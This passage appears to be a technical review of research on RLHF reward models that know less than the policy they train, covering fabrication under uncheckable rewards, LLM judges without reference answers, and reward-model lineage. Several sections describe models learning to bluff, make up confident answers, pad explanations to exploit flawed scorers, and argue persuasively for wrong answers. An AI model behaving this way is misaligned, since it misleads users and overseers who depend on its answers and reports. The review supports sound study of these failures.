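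A written answer may not show how uncertain the model was. Mason and Anand (2026), in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, asked models from four families how confident they were in their answers. They measured how well confidence separated correct answers from fabrications, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Stated confidence scored between 0.28 and 0.36, so the models tended to report more confidence when they were making things up. A measure of uncertainty computed from the models' token probabilities scored 0.757. A reward model that receives only the finished text has no access to those probabilities.

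Suppose the policy initially abstains on 70% of the questions where its internal signal points to an error, and on 20% of the rest. A scorer that cannot check answers gives +1 for any answer and 0 for abstaining, so the odds of answering grow by the same factor, e^(1/β), in both groups. With β = 1, the abstention rates fall to 46% and 8%. With β = 0.2, which lets the policy move much further, they fall to 1.5% and 0.2%. The policy still has the signal, but the reward for answering outweighs it so heavily that it hardly affects what the policy does. A scorer that could check answers would widen the gap between the two abstention rates, because answers in the first group would often lose points.

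Mason and Anand prove a similar result. They consider an answer that is correct in one situation and fabricated in another, and that would take the supervisor too much effort to verify in either. The supervisor sees the same text in both situations and gives the same reward, so training cannot teach the policy to answer in one and abstain in the other. They conclude that the policy must behave identically in both, but this doesn't follow from their premises. Equal rewards can shrink an initial difference in behaviour without removing it, as the abstention rates above illustrate. They also limit the claim to supervision during deployment, because they say people who label training data can take as long as they need. For RLHF, that exemption helps only if labellers use the time to check facts and the reward model retains what they find.

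Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) tested this in *Honesty Is a Race*. In one task, a small language model has to say whether a program has a bug. If it says "buggy", it must supply an input that makes the program fail, and it earns a reward only if a checker confirms the failure. If it says "correct", it earns a fixed reward without any check, so it can always earn that reward by bluffing that a buggy program is correct. The model should stay honest if the reward for a confirmed bug, multiplied by its chance of finding one, exceeds the fixed reward.

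The experiments covered seven set-ups across logic puzzles, programs and school mathematics. No run collapsed when honest attempts earned a higher average reward than bluffing at the start. Runs that started well below that threshold usually collapsed. Just below it, some models recovered because the checker's feedback improved their attempts until honest attempts earned more than bluffing. To isolate this effect, matched trials rewarded honest attempts at random, at the same average rate. Below the threshold, all nine random-reward runs collapsed, while five of the nine with a real checker survived. Rewarding honest attempts too highly caused the opposite error. When they earned three times as much as bluffing on average, the two code models ended up recognising only 45% and 52% of correct programs as correct.

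In the logic puzzles, Bottman and Oblomkov also examined ten models that had collapsed into bluffing, using a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal representation. They had fitted the probe before training to distinguish true claims from false ones. In the collapsed models, it still ranked a random true claim above a random false one 92% to 99% of the time, so the models still represented the distinction even though their answers no longer reflected it. These models had only 3 billion parameters, and the experimenters deliberately rewarded bluffs, so the result shows what such a reward can do but not how often learned reward models create one.

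### Does training exploit what the reward model misses?

A sceptical scorer is an exception to the first step of the Llama 2 argument, because it penalises both the errors and the truths that it cannot recognise. It cannot single out the errors unless they leave some trace in the text. In Mason and Anand's tests, response length was a weak sign of fabrication, scoring 0.63 on the same scale, because made-up answers tended to be longer. But a policy can learn to write shorter fabrications, so a reward model that relied on length would soon lose the signal.

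The second step, that training exploits this blindness, holds only under some conditions. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to explain why a security program had allowed or blocked a request. They could calculate exactly which features of the request affected the decision, so they could compare each explanation's true score with the scores from several flawed scorers.

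One scorer could not detect padding, and the model learned to cite nearly every feature. In the main run, the model's true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667, while the flawed scorer gave it 0.940. With an exact scorer, the true score rose to 0.871 on average. Another scorer checked only whether the explanation stated the right decision. Nearly every explanation did and so earned the same reward, and the model learned nothing in 137 of the 150 training steps. Its true score ended at 0.714, close to where it began. Scorers that used an outdated copy of the security program gave scores that were far too low but mostly in the right order, and they did no measurable harm.

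Scorers that marked too generously did 2.3 times as much damage as those that marked too harshly, for the same amount of misranking. Generous scorers were also more harmful in a second implementation, but the ratio was uncertain and the damage from the padding scorer was much smaller. Kang and colleagues had predicted this asymmetry for factual writing, reasoning that if a reward model mistakes a false statement for a true one, training encourages more statements like it. But the explanation task had no "I don't know" option, so harsh scorers could not train a policy to withhold answers it knows, as they do in the quiz.

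A policy can learn to exploit a scorer's error only if the error is systematic and the policy produces the feature that triggers it often enough for training to reinforce that feature. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) calls an error systematic if it depends on something like format or a keyword, and random if its probability depends on nothing about the query or response except whether the response is correct. The policy already writes an exact birth year in half of its biographies of Marten, which is easily often enough. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) reports that systematic errors can slow training, limit its results or make it collapse, and that a scorer's initial error rates do not reliably predict which will happen.

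Human feedback provides evidence too. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) recounts a 2024 experiment by Wen and colleagues in which RLHF made a model's answers look considerably better to people (a higher J_obs in the notation above) while their correctness (J) stagnated or declined. This fits deceptive inflation, although the averages alone cannot rule out that people had underrated the model before RLHF.

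*Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) argues that part of the fault lies in the policy. In its theory, a model acts on a simplified picture of what earns reward. If that picture does not distinguish approval from accuracy, better rewards may fail to restore truthful behaviour. This could matter for models that reason about what their evaluators want, but PPO can produce confident falsehoods without any such picture. It is enough that the reward model gives generous scores to claims it cannot check.

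A reward model can be useful without knowing as much as the policy. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyses scorers that accept some wrong answers and reject some right ones. As long as they accept right answers more often than wrong ones, these errors mainly slow learning down. But that result only covers which answer the policy prefers. Whether the policy abstains depends on how much a wrong answer earns. Suppose a scorer accepts 90% of right answers and 70% of wrong ones, and it gives 2 points for each answer it accepts and deducts 3 for each it rejects. Right answers then earn 1.5 points on average and wrong ones 0.5. The policy learns to give the right answer when it knows it, but when it doesn't, making one up still earns more than abstaining, which earns 0.

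## What happens in experiments when the reward model lacks the knowledge it needs?

The quiz arithmetic depends on q, the share of uncheckable answers that a scorer treats as true. Experiments by Kang and colleagues show that a real reward model's q comes from the labels on training examples that required knowledge the model lacked.

### The blind guess

Fine-tuning works differently on familiar and unfamiliar examples. If the pretrained model already associates a question with its answer, fine-tuning can build on that association. If it doesn't, the model can still reduce its loss by learning what the answers to such questions tend to look like. The best it can do without using the question is

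P_unf = argmin_P Σ L(P, s_i),

where the sum runs over the unfamiliar training examples, s_i is the label or reward attached to example i, and L is the loss. Kang and colleagues call this prediction a "blind guess". Their hypothesis is that a fine-tuned model falls back on it whenever a new question is unfamiliar.

The experiments used Llama 2 7B with MMLU, which is multiple-choice, and TriviaQA, which asks for short answers. The pretrained model answered each TriviaQA question twelve times, and the number of wrong answers measured how unfamiliar the question was. Only the labels on the unfamiliar training examples changed between training runs. In one MMLU run, half of the unfamiliar training questions had the answer B and half had C. The model still favoured the right letter on familiar test questions, but its predictions drifted towards an even split between B and C on less familiar ones.

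In a TriviaQA experiment, one model was trained with unfamiliar questions labelled "I don't know", and it gave that answer more often as test questions became less familiar. Another model was trained with just as many "I don't know" labels, but they were not tied to unfamiliar questions. How often that model abstained did not depend on familiarity. So when a model learns to abstain depends on which training questions have the label, not only on how many do.

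The reward models in these tests were trained to read a question and an answer and predict 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Half of the familiar training examples had right answers. The unfamiliar examples had only right answers in the first model's training set and only wrong answers in the second's. As the test questions became less familiar, the first model's scores moved towards 1 and the second's towards 0, whether the answer was right or wrong.

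Real training sets are less extreme, but the same reasoning applies. If 80% of the claims that a reward model could not check during training were labeled true, it would behave like the scorer with q = 0.8 in the Marten example. The share of these claims that are actually true depends largely on who wrote the responses.

### Two reward models from one base

In a second experiment, Kang and colleagues varied the writer. The tasks were close to the Marten example, and involved writing biographies and summarising film and book plots. FActScore, an automated tool that checks text against retrieved documents, counted the true and false facts in each response. As in the quiz, a response gained 2 points for each true fact and lost 3 for each false one. FActScore was too slow and expensive to score every response during PPO, so Kang and colleagues trained reward models to predict its scores.

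The "standard" reward model learned from responses by GPT-3.5, and the "conservative" one learned from responses to the same prompts by Llama 2 7B, the model it was built on. GPT-3.5, the stronger model, can write true biographies of people the reward model knows nothing about. Those biographies get high scores, so the standard reward model learns that unfamiliar claims tend to be true. Llama 2 7B makes up much more when it writes about people it doesn't know, so the conservative reward model learns that unfamiliar claims tend to be false. The standard reward model's problem resembles the one Gao described for imitation. It learns to score claims as if a better-informed writer had made them, but the policy it scores is not better informed.

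On new responses from the fine-tuned policy, the standard reward model greatly overestimated the scores for unfamiliar subjects, and the conservative one did not. Kang and colleagues then trained a policy against each with PPO, using the same prompts and settings. The average share of true facts was:

| Training | Biographies | Plots |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Then PPO with the standard reward model | 0.53 | 0.54 |
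| Then PPO with the conservative reward model | 0.64 | 0.80 |

The standard reward model also helped, but only about a third as much as the conservative one on biographies and about a quarter as much on plots. Only the policies trained with the conservative reward model averaged above the 60% threshold that these rewards imply.

The conservative policy stated about as many true facts as the standard one and far fewer false ones, even though a harsh scorer can suppress true statements too, as it does in the quiz when q is 0.5. It avoided false statements partly by being vaguer. Asked about *The Whales of August*, the policy with supervised fine-tuning alone set the film in a named town in Maine and listed the characters and actors. The conservative policy wrote only that two elderly sisters live together in Maine. Asked about *Sam and Friends*, an old puppet show, the policy with supervised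 fine-tuning alone invented a yellow dog and its owner, a boy called Jimmy. The conservative policy got the puppets right but called the show a series of short films.

This result bears directly on the Llama 2 argument, because a shared base did not prevent overestimation. The conservative reward model and all three policies started from Llama 2 7B, and the set-up implies that the standard reward model did too. Matching the reward model to the model that wrote its training responses did help, because the two had the same gaps in knowledge. Meta's team had this match too, since its labellers compared responses from its own chat models. But Kang and colleagues took their labels from a tool that looked facts up. If labellers reward a confident biography without checking it, training on responses from the policy's own lineage will not make the reward model conservative.

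In this comparison, GPT-3.5's responses differ from Llama's in style as well as knowledge. Reward models become less accurate on text unlike their training data, so some of the standard model's overestimation may come from the difference in style. The tests on MMLU and TriviaQA avoid this problem because only the labels on unfamiliar examples changed, but they did not include policy training. FActScore also supplied both the training labels and the final measurements, so a policy that learned to exploit FActScore's mistakes would look more truthful than it was.

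### A reading test without the story

Developers can also create a knowledge gap by leaving information out of the reward model's input. This happened in the 2024 experiment by Wen and colleagues, in which RLHF made answers more convincing to people but no more correct. In one task, the policy answered questions about long stories from the QuALITY dataset by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. During PPO the reward model's scores rose, but accuracy fell from about 52% to about 50%, which is chance level.

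Three researchers who had hoped to build on this work later read the code and found that the reward model received the question, the two answers and the policy's argument, but not the story. The policy received only the first 482 tokens of the story, about an eighth of Llama 2's context window. The researchers used GPT-4o to check whether the shortened stories still contained enough information to determine the answer. It classified 88.6% of the training examples and 86.4% of the validation examples as insufficient. These classifications are reasonably credible, because GPT-4o chose the right answer more than 90% of the time when given the full stories.

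On most questions, neither model had the relevant part of the story, so the policy had no knowledge that the reward model lacked. When the researchers reran the original code, each trained policy gave the same letter about 98% of the time, A in some runs and B in others. The supervised checkpoint that Wen and colleagues had released already chose B 88.5% of the time. PPO could still make the arguments sound more persuasive, and the reward model could score that without the story.

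The researchers then gave both models the full story. To fit it in, they replaced Llama 2 7B with Llama 3.1 8B, which can read far longer texts. They also had the policy reason before answering and rewrote the reward model's prompt. This time, accuracy rose from 49% before PPO to 72% after, and the reward model's scores rose too.

One more run makes the result harder to interpret. The researchers kept the new model and prompts but again withheld the story from the reward model and shortened the policy's copy. Accuracy stayed near chance, so the missing text explains why the policy learned so little. But the reward hacking did not return, in which scores had risen while accuracy fell. Either the older model or the older prompts must have contributed to it, and the researchers didn't test the two separately. This fits the second step of the Llama 2 argument, that a reward model's lack of knowledge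 does not by itself push a policy towards wrong answers. The original fall in accuracy was also only about two points.

Wen and colleagues replied that they had deliberately withheld the story from the reward model, which stood in for people who have no time to check a long text. They said that the judges in earlier experiments on AI debate had not read the story either, and that they had not prompted the policy to deceive anyone or explicitly rewarded deception. As for the shortened stories, they said that popular reinforcement learning software often truncates its inputs and that many companies cannot afford to train on long ones. The researchers who examined the code noted that the debate judges had other help, such as a tool that verified quotations, and that the original paper did not mention the missing text.

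The reply is convincing about the reward model, since the experiment set out to study a scorer that cannot check answers, but it is less convincing about the policy. An experiment can show that RLHF teaches a model to argue for answers it could have recognised as wrong only if the model has enough information to recognise them. Here the policy had enough of the story for only about one question in eight. The re-examination is also limited, because it covered only the version of the task with a general-purpose reward model, used a small computing budget, and did not repeat the tests with human evaluators. The researchers examined the original experiment's programming task but did not rerun it.

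### Can a judge grade a question it cannot answer?

In these experiments, it is hard to separate a reward model's lack of knowledge from its other faults. Researchers can separate them more directly with an AI judge, a language model prompted to grade responses. Unlike a reward model, a judge can also answer the questions itself, so researchers can compare its grading on questions it answers correctly with its grading on questions it answers incorrectly.

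*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) tested models as judges, using 160 questions written by finance professionals and 40 questions on mathematics and reasoning. Six models answered every question, and three human annotators graded each of the 1,200 responses. Five of the models then served as judges. In one test, each judge read a right and a wrong response to the same question and had to pick the right one. The judge had either no reference answer, one it had written itself, or one written by a person.

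The results are given as Cohen's κ, which adjusts the rate of agreement for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A κ of 1 means perfect agreement with the human graders, and 0 means no more than chance would produce.

| Judge | Could the judge answer? | No reference | Own reference | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
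| GPT-4o | No | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Yes | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | No | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi-4 | Yes | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Phi-4 | No | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Yes | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | No | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | Yes | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | No | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

Without a reference answer, every judge's agreement was lower on the questions it could not answer. A human-written reference restored most of the agreement, which suggests that the main problem was the missing answer rather than responses that were hard to grade. References the judges wrote themselves didn't help on these questions, because they repeated the judges' mistakes.

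Having a reference answer made more difference than the size of the judge. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with human-written references reached a κ of 0.63 when grading responses one at a time, while GPT-4o without references reached 0.47. References written by GPT-4o worked nearly as well as human ones if people had verified them. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, the judges' κ was 0.21 with deliberately wrong references and 0.46 with no reference.

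Krumdick and colleagues also tested the five reward models that then ranked highest on a standard benchmark. Their κ for picking the right response ranged from 0.24 to 0.44, which corresponds to about 62% to 72% accuracy because each pair contained one right and one wrong response. All five judges did better than the reward models when given a human reference. The test can't show whether the reward models lacked the financial knowledge or had it and scored something else.

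Later work confirms that judges without a reference answer tend to give wrong answers too much credit. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) cites Chalamalasetti and Vajjala's *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer* (2026) for this finding. In experiments covering three languages, Chalamalasetti and Vajjala first measured what judges knew about the task, then varied whether the prompt contained a reference and where it appeared.

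Using stronger judges has not solved the problem. In *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026) used 755 questions about perovskite solar cells, such as the median efficiency of a certain kind of device. They computed the answers from a database of 45,441 device records. Six systems built on the same small model answered every question, and only 20.4% of their answers were right. Claude Opus 5.5 graded these answers almost perfectly when it was given the computed answer (κ = 0.982), but κ fell to 0.557 without it. It still agreed with the computed grades 84.9% of the time, but a judge that rejected everything would have agreed 79.6% of the time. Adding up to eight retrieved passages raised κ only to 0.576, because a few passages are rarely enough to determine a statistic that depends on hundreds of papers.

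Two smaller judges, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-8B, fell to 0.087 and 0.112 without the computed answers. Both gave the top rank to the system that answered from memory, although it was right only 4.2% of the time, and they accepted 67.9% and 91.3% of its wrong answers. Han and colleagues did not train a policy, but suppose a developer trained one against these judges, with 2 points for each accepted answer, −3 for each rejected one and 0 for abstaining. A wrong answer from memory would earn about 0.4 points on average from the first judge and 1.6 from the second, so training would favour making up answers over abstaining.

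Claude Opus 5.5 was stricter. Without the computed answers, it rejected 30.7% of right answers and accepted 11.1% of wrong ones. But it accepted 46.6% of the wrong answers from the one system that could query the database, some of which contained subtle errors, such as computing a mean instead of a median. So a judge that is strict overall can still often accept one kind of error, and training can exploit that kind of systematic weakness.

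However, *SciEx* (2024), a benchmark of university science exams, found that the stronger models of the time graded whole exams quite reliably, although they were far from perfect at solving them. Checking an answer can be easier than producing one, and errors on single questions partly cancel out over an exam. Errors also cancelled out in the solar cell study, where Claude Opus 5.5, given the retrieved passages, estimated the systems' overall accuracy at 20.8%, very close to the true 20.4%, despite rejecting a third of the right answers. Such estimates may be good enough for comparing finished models, but PPO learns from scores on individual responses.

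Giving a judge a reference answer does not always make its grading accurate. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced correct references with false ones and found that judges often failed to follow a reference that conflicted with what they had learned in training. This can help when the reference is false, and Krumdick and colleagues several times saw GPT-4o overrule a false reference and grade the response correctly. But a judge with a mistaken belief may also ignore a correct reference. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* reports that judges give low scores to correct answers that the reference omits, and that averaging several judges does not remove an error they share. A detailed marking scheme can help when no single reference answer is enough. In *FrontierFinance* (2026), a benchmark of long financial tasks, a marking scheme raised the correlation between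 a judge's scores and expert grades from 0.204 to 0.627.

Which information helps a judge also depends on the task. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) compared judges with and without the source material that a response was supposed to be faithful to. On a benchmark of factual claims, the best judge without the source had a balanced accuracy of 0.587, where 0.5 is chance, and the worst judge with it had 0.775. The judges differed in price by a factor of 10 or more. Reference answers helped on questions with a single answer. On news summaries, where many summaries are acceptable, adding a correct reference summary to the source removed most of the benefit of having the source.

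A judge without the source can miss unjustified caution as well as fabrication. In one case from the data, a user asked for the average cost of adding a second floor to a house, and the assistant answered that the retrieved passages didn't say, although one of them gave a price range per square foot. A judge that saw only the answer missed the mistake in all three attempts, but identified it when given the passages. A reward model that has learned to favour "I don't know" could likewise miss the unjustified caution in a biography that leaves out Marten's birth year even though the policy has read her obituary.

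Kumar and colleagues also had a model revise its responses using a judge's feedback, which applies some of the same pressure as RLHF without changing any weights. In an instruction-following task, the judge saw the response but not the instructions. The share of requirements met fell from 84% to 70%, and each further round of feedback made the responses worse. Telling the model to revise without feedback raised the share to 87%, and giving it an exact list of the unmet requirements raised it to 90%. A judge that saw the user's request but not the detailed constraints lowered the share nearly as much as one that saw neither. Answers to factual questions, where the judge lacked only the source, also ended up worse than they started. On arithmetic, the loss was within the noise.

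## Does starting the reward model from the policy's own lineage help?

Many developers now do what Meta did. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) describes starting the reward model from the policy's supervised fine-tuned checkpoint as typical practice. If step 3 of the argument is right, this should help, because two models started from one checkpoint begin with the same knowledge from pretraining. But the practice could also help for reasons unrelated to knowledge, so a measured benefit isn't by itself evidence for step 3.

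### Seventeen reward models for one policy

The most direct evidence comes from *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025). While developing a new benchmark, the team trained 120 reward models, then ran PPO on a single policy with 17 reward models. The policy was Tulu 3 8B SFT, the Allen Institute for AI's (Ai2) supervised fine-tune of Meta's pretrained Llama 3.1 8B. It averaged 54.1 on nine tasks before PPO. A sibling model trained directly on the Tulu preference data, without a separate reward model, averaged 60.3.

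Most of the reward models started from Tulu 3 8B SFT itself or from Tulu 3 8B RL, a later checkpoint of the same training. Three started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Meta's chat model. The reward models were trained on Ai2's Tulu preference data, whose prompts matched those used in PPO, on a collection called Skywork, or on both. As a control, Malik and colleagues trained some reward models on flipped preferences. They also gave each reward model a best-of-16 test, in which it chose among responses the policy had written before PPO.

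| Starting model | Preference data | Runs | Benchmark score | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu SFT or RL | Tulu, or both | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Tulu SFT | Skywork only | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu, or both | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Tulu SFT | Poor controls | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |

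(The last two columns average over different sets of tasks, so they can't be compared with each other.)

The reward models built on Llama Instruct had the highest benchmark scores and chose the best responses, yet they barely improved the policy. Accuracy hardly mattered among the nine reward models in the first row, since their benchmark scores differed by up to 19 points but the policies they trained finished within 1.2 points of one another.

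Some of the runs differ only in the reward model's starting model. With Tulu data, the policy scored 59.5 and 60.3 with two reward models that started from Tulu SFT, and 56.4 with one that started from Llama Instruct. With both datasets, it scored 60.4 with Tulu SFT as the starting model, and 54.5 and 55.8 with Llama Instruct. These gaps range from 3.1 to 5.9 points, while runs that also shared a starting model differed by at most 1.3, so the effect is probably real, although the evidence comes from three reward models and one policy.

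Malik and colleagues conclude that the reward model should come from the policy's lineage. They advise developers to apply the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own checkpoint instead of using that model directly. The exact checkpoint seems to matter less, since the two reward models that started from Tulu RL did about as well as those that started from Tulu SFT.

### Did the Llama-based reward models lack knowledge?

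Missing knowledge is unlikely to explain the gap. Tulu SFT and Llama Instruct were both trained from the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B, so they started with the same knowledge. Step 3 could explain the result only if Meta's later training erased knowledge that Ai2's training preserved, and erased enough of it to lower the policy's score by several points.

The best-of-16 results suggest that the Llama-based reward models could recognise good answers from this policy, since all three chose better among its responses than every Tulu-based reward model. On the benchmark's factuality questions, the best Llama-based reward model trained on Tulu data also scored slightly higher than the best one based on Tulu SFT, at 75.4 against 74.3.

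The experiment also never varied pretraining, although step 3 is mainly about what pretraining supplies. It compared two ways of fine-tuning one pretrained model. Malik and colleagues used only reward models that shared the policy's tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens, because others are complicated to use with PPO. This excluded reward models built on Qwen, for example.

### Good rankings can still teach slowly

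A reward model can do well at best-of-N and badly at PPO because the two methods use its scores differently. Best-of-N returns the right answer whether it outscores the others by 0.01 or by 10, but PPO's result depends on the size of the gap. At the β of 0.05 used in these experiments, a gap of 0.01 multiplies the odds of the right answer by only 1.2 at the optimum, while a gap of 0.1 multiplies them by 7.4.

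Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, turned this observation into a theorem. They define reward variance as

Var[r] = E[ ( r(x, y) − E[r(x, y)] )² ],

where the responses y to a prompt x come from the policy. It is high when the reward model gives clearly different scores to responses that the policy is likely to write. They prove that the time needed to raise the average true reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to Var^(−1/3), with the variance averaged over the training prompts. Cutting the variance to an eighth therefore doubles this minimum time, however accurately the reward model ranks the responses.

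Missing knowledge is one possible cause of low variance. In the earlier example, the policy omits Elsa Marten's birth year in half of its drafts (0 points), correctly writes 1887 in 20% (2 points) and gives a wrong year in 30% (−3 points). A scorer that can identify the correct year produces a variance of 3.25. One that can't check the year but correctly estimates that 40% of the stated years are right gives every year −1 point, for a variance of 0.25. If all prompts were like this one, the minimum time would be 2.4 times as long. But a well-informed reward model can also have low variance, because it wasn't trained to spread out the scores of this policy's responses.

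In their main experiment, Razin and colleagues started five reward models from the same checkpoint as the policy, a fine-tuned Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters. The reward models differed only in the share of training comparisons that used the policy's own responses. As that share rose from 0% to 100%, reward variance doubled from 0.314 to 0.630, and accuracy on the policy's responses rose from 58.7% to 66.0%. Accuracy on other models' responses fell from 76.2% to 63.0%. The choice of training responses therefore had a large effect on how well the reward model could separate the policy's outputs, even with a shared lineage.

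They also shrank the true scores a thousandfold on half of the prompts, which produced a reward model that ranked every pair correctly but had low variance. It improved the policy more slowly than reward models that made many mistakes. However, the correlation between variance and the gain in true reward after one epoch of training was 0.83 in the main experiment, but 0.41 and 0.26 in two variations with a smaller policy. Each figure is based on only a handful of reward models. High variance can also come from confident mistakes. A public reward model called RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every policy tested, and training on it raised its own score most, but the true reward didn't rise to match because the model's accuracy was low.

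These results help explain the two Skywork runs. The Tulu preference data includes responses by Tulu SFT, the policy itself, so a reward model trained on Skywork alone had less training in telling such responses apart. It was also trained on different prompts, which is the explanation Malik and colleagues favour.

The three Llama-based reward models did learn from the Tulu data, so the cause for them would have to be in the starting network. The table of 17 runs doesn't include their reward variance. It also gives only the best checkpoint from each run, so a policy that hardly changed would look the same as one that improved slightly and then collapsed. A plot of the reward model's own scores during training would distinguish the two, because the scores would rise slowly if the problem were low variance and quickly if it were reward hacking.

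### Other explanations for the gap

Reward models may also score on different scales. Halving every score changes the best policy in the same way as doubling β, so a reward model with a narrow range of scores leaves the policy close to where it started. Malik and colleagues repeated the Llama-based runs with β reduced from 0.05 to 0.0325, and the gap remained. That reduction would compensate for a range about a third narrower, but not for a much larger difference.

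Style could also contribute. Reward models tend to score text from their own base model slightly higher, so the Llama-based ones may have pushed the policy towards Llama Instruct's style while the KL penalty kept it close to Tulu's.

A more mundane possibility is a mismatch in formatting. The need for a shared tokenizer suggests that the software passes the policy's tokens straight to the reward model. Tulu and Llama Instruct mark conversation turns differently, so unless the reward models were trained on Tulu's format, they may have been scoring text in an unfamiliar format during PPO. This is a guess, but it would be easy to check.

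Alternatively, the Llama-based reward models might work poorly for any policy. The experiment trained only one policy, so it can't distinguish a bad match from a bad reward model. Training Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with both kinds of reward model would help distinguish them. If the mismatch matters, the Llama-based reward models should give better results with that policy.

### Errors that harm one policy and not another

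A reward model can suit one policy better than another even if both policies have the same knowledge. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analysed which scoring errors change the course of training. Their theory covers a simplified policy with one prompt and exact updates, and sorts errors by their effect on the true reward:

- **Harmful errors** give a bad response a high score, which leads to reward hacking, or a middling score, which can hold the policy up if it writes that response more often than the best one.
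- **Benign errors** involve responses that score below the policy's average, which training generally makes rarer anyway, or responses that the policy almost never writes.
- **Beneficial errors** give a low score to a mediocre response that would otherwise have distracted the policy from a better one.

Their simulation shows most clearly how a reward error can help. The best response has a true reward of 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and the rest −1. The policy initially writes the mediocre response half the time and the best one between 5% and 15% of the time. With the true rewards, training first makes the mediocre response dominant, and progress then stalls. If the scorer wrongly gives the mediocre response −1, the policy moves directly to the best one.

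Suppose a policy has Marten's birth year, 1887, in its weights but usually omits it. A reward model that scores the omission almost as highly as the correct year could keep the policy writing vague biographies, while one that scores the omission too low could help it learn to state the year sooner. If the year isn't in the policy's weights, scoring the omission too low would encourage it to guess, unless the reward model could detect wrong guesses. Whether the error helps or harms depends on what is in the policy's weights and how often it already writes each version of the biography.

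Shang and colleagues then trained four small policies with each of 13 public reward models, using RLOO, a simpler relative of PPO. The effect of a reward model varied widely between policies. InternLM2 1.8B, a small reward model from another family, raised the true reward of OLMo 2 1B more than any other reward model did. But it made Llama 3.2 1B Instruct much worse, and that policy's new responses beat its old ones in fewer than 1% of comparisons. The reward model's ranking accuracy on the training prompts was 82.8% in both cases.

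Six of the reward models are from the Skywork-V2 series, which includes versions built on Llama and on Qwen3 in several sizes. Comparing them roughly tests whether lineage matters across different pretrained models. The table shows the increase in true reward for each pairing.

| Policy | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.2 1B | Qwen3 0.6B | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 0.238 | 0.286 | 0.277 | 0.272 | 0.268 | 0.281 |
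| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 0.362 | 0.390 | 0.384 | 0.390 | 0.383 | 0.389 |
| OLMo 2 1B SFT | 0.213 | 0.234 | 0.238 | 0.241 | 0.225 | 0.226 |
| Qwen3 1.7B Base | 2.179 | 2.213 | 2.200 | 2.203 | 2.201 | 2.214 |

A reward model from the policy's own family had no clear advantage. For Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, the reward model built on Llama 3.2 1B tied with the one built on Qwen3 1.7B. For the Qwen policy, the small Llama-based reward model did slightly better than the Qwen-based one that was the same size as the policy. The reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B came last in the series for all four policies, including the two Llama policies.

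The same experiments include a reward model that Ai2 built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and released with its benchmark. It ranked between 10th and 13th of the 13 for every policy. It may not be one of the three from the PPO runs, but its low rankings make it more plausible that those three were poor for training policies in general.

The "true reward" in these experiments is the score of another reward model, ArmoRM, which stands in for human judgement. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) also used a reward model this way, to study how policy and reward model size affect training. This makes large experiments practical, but it would miss a gap in factual knowledge wherever the stand-in has the same gap. The table is therefore evidence against a general advantage from shared lineage, but much weaker evidence about hallucination.

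Razin and colleagues also tested public reward models on policies from different families, and again the best choice depended on the policy. A reward model built on Llama 3.2 3B was the best of four for the fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B policy, as the lineage argument predicts. But it was also the best for Pythia 2.8B, which comes from an unrelated family.

*Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) used GRPO, another relative of PPO, to train Tulu 3 8B SFT, the same policy as Malik and colleagues, with 17 reward models built on various base models. Accuracy on the paper's own benchmark of cultural awareness accounted for more than 60% of the variation in the policies' results, while accuracy on an older multilingual benchmark accounted for less than 10%. So across reward models with different origins, competence in the relevant subject predicted success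 well. Lineage could still have contributed, particularly if the reward models closest to Tulu also scored well on the cultural benchmark.

### What the starting model contributes

Even if shared lineage isn't what matters, a reward model has to get its facts from somewhere, and the starting model is the obvious source. The factuality section of Malik and colleagues' benchmark tests this more directly than the PPO runs do. A reward model reads four responses to a question and has to give the highest score to the accurate one, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. Two AI judges had to agree on which responses were accurate. These are the best results for reward models trained on both Tulu and Skywork data, with the mathematics section for comparison:

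| Starting model | Factuality | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Base | 72.0 | 61.2 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | 73.3 | 57.9 |
| Tulu 3 8B RL | 76.4 | 61.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 74.3 | 61.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 74.7 | 71.6 |
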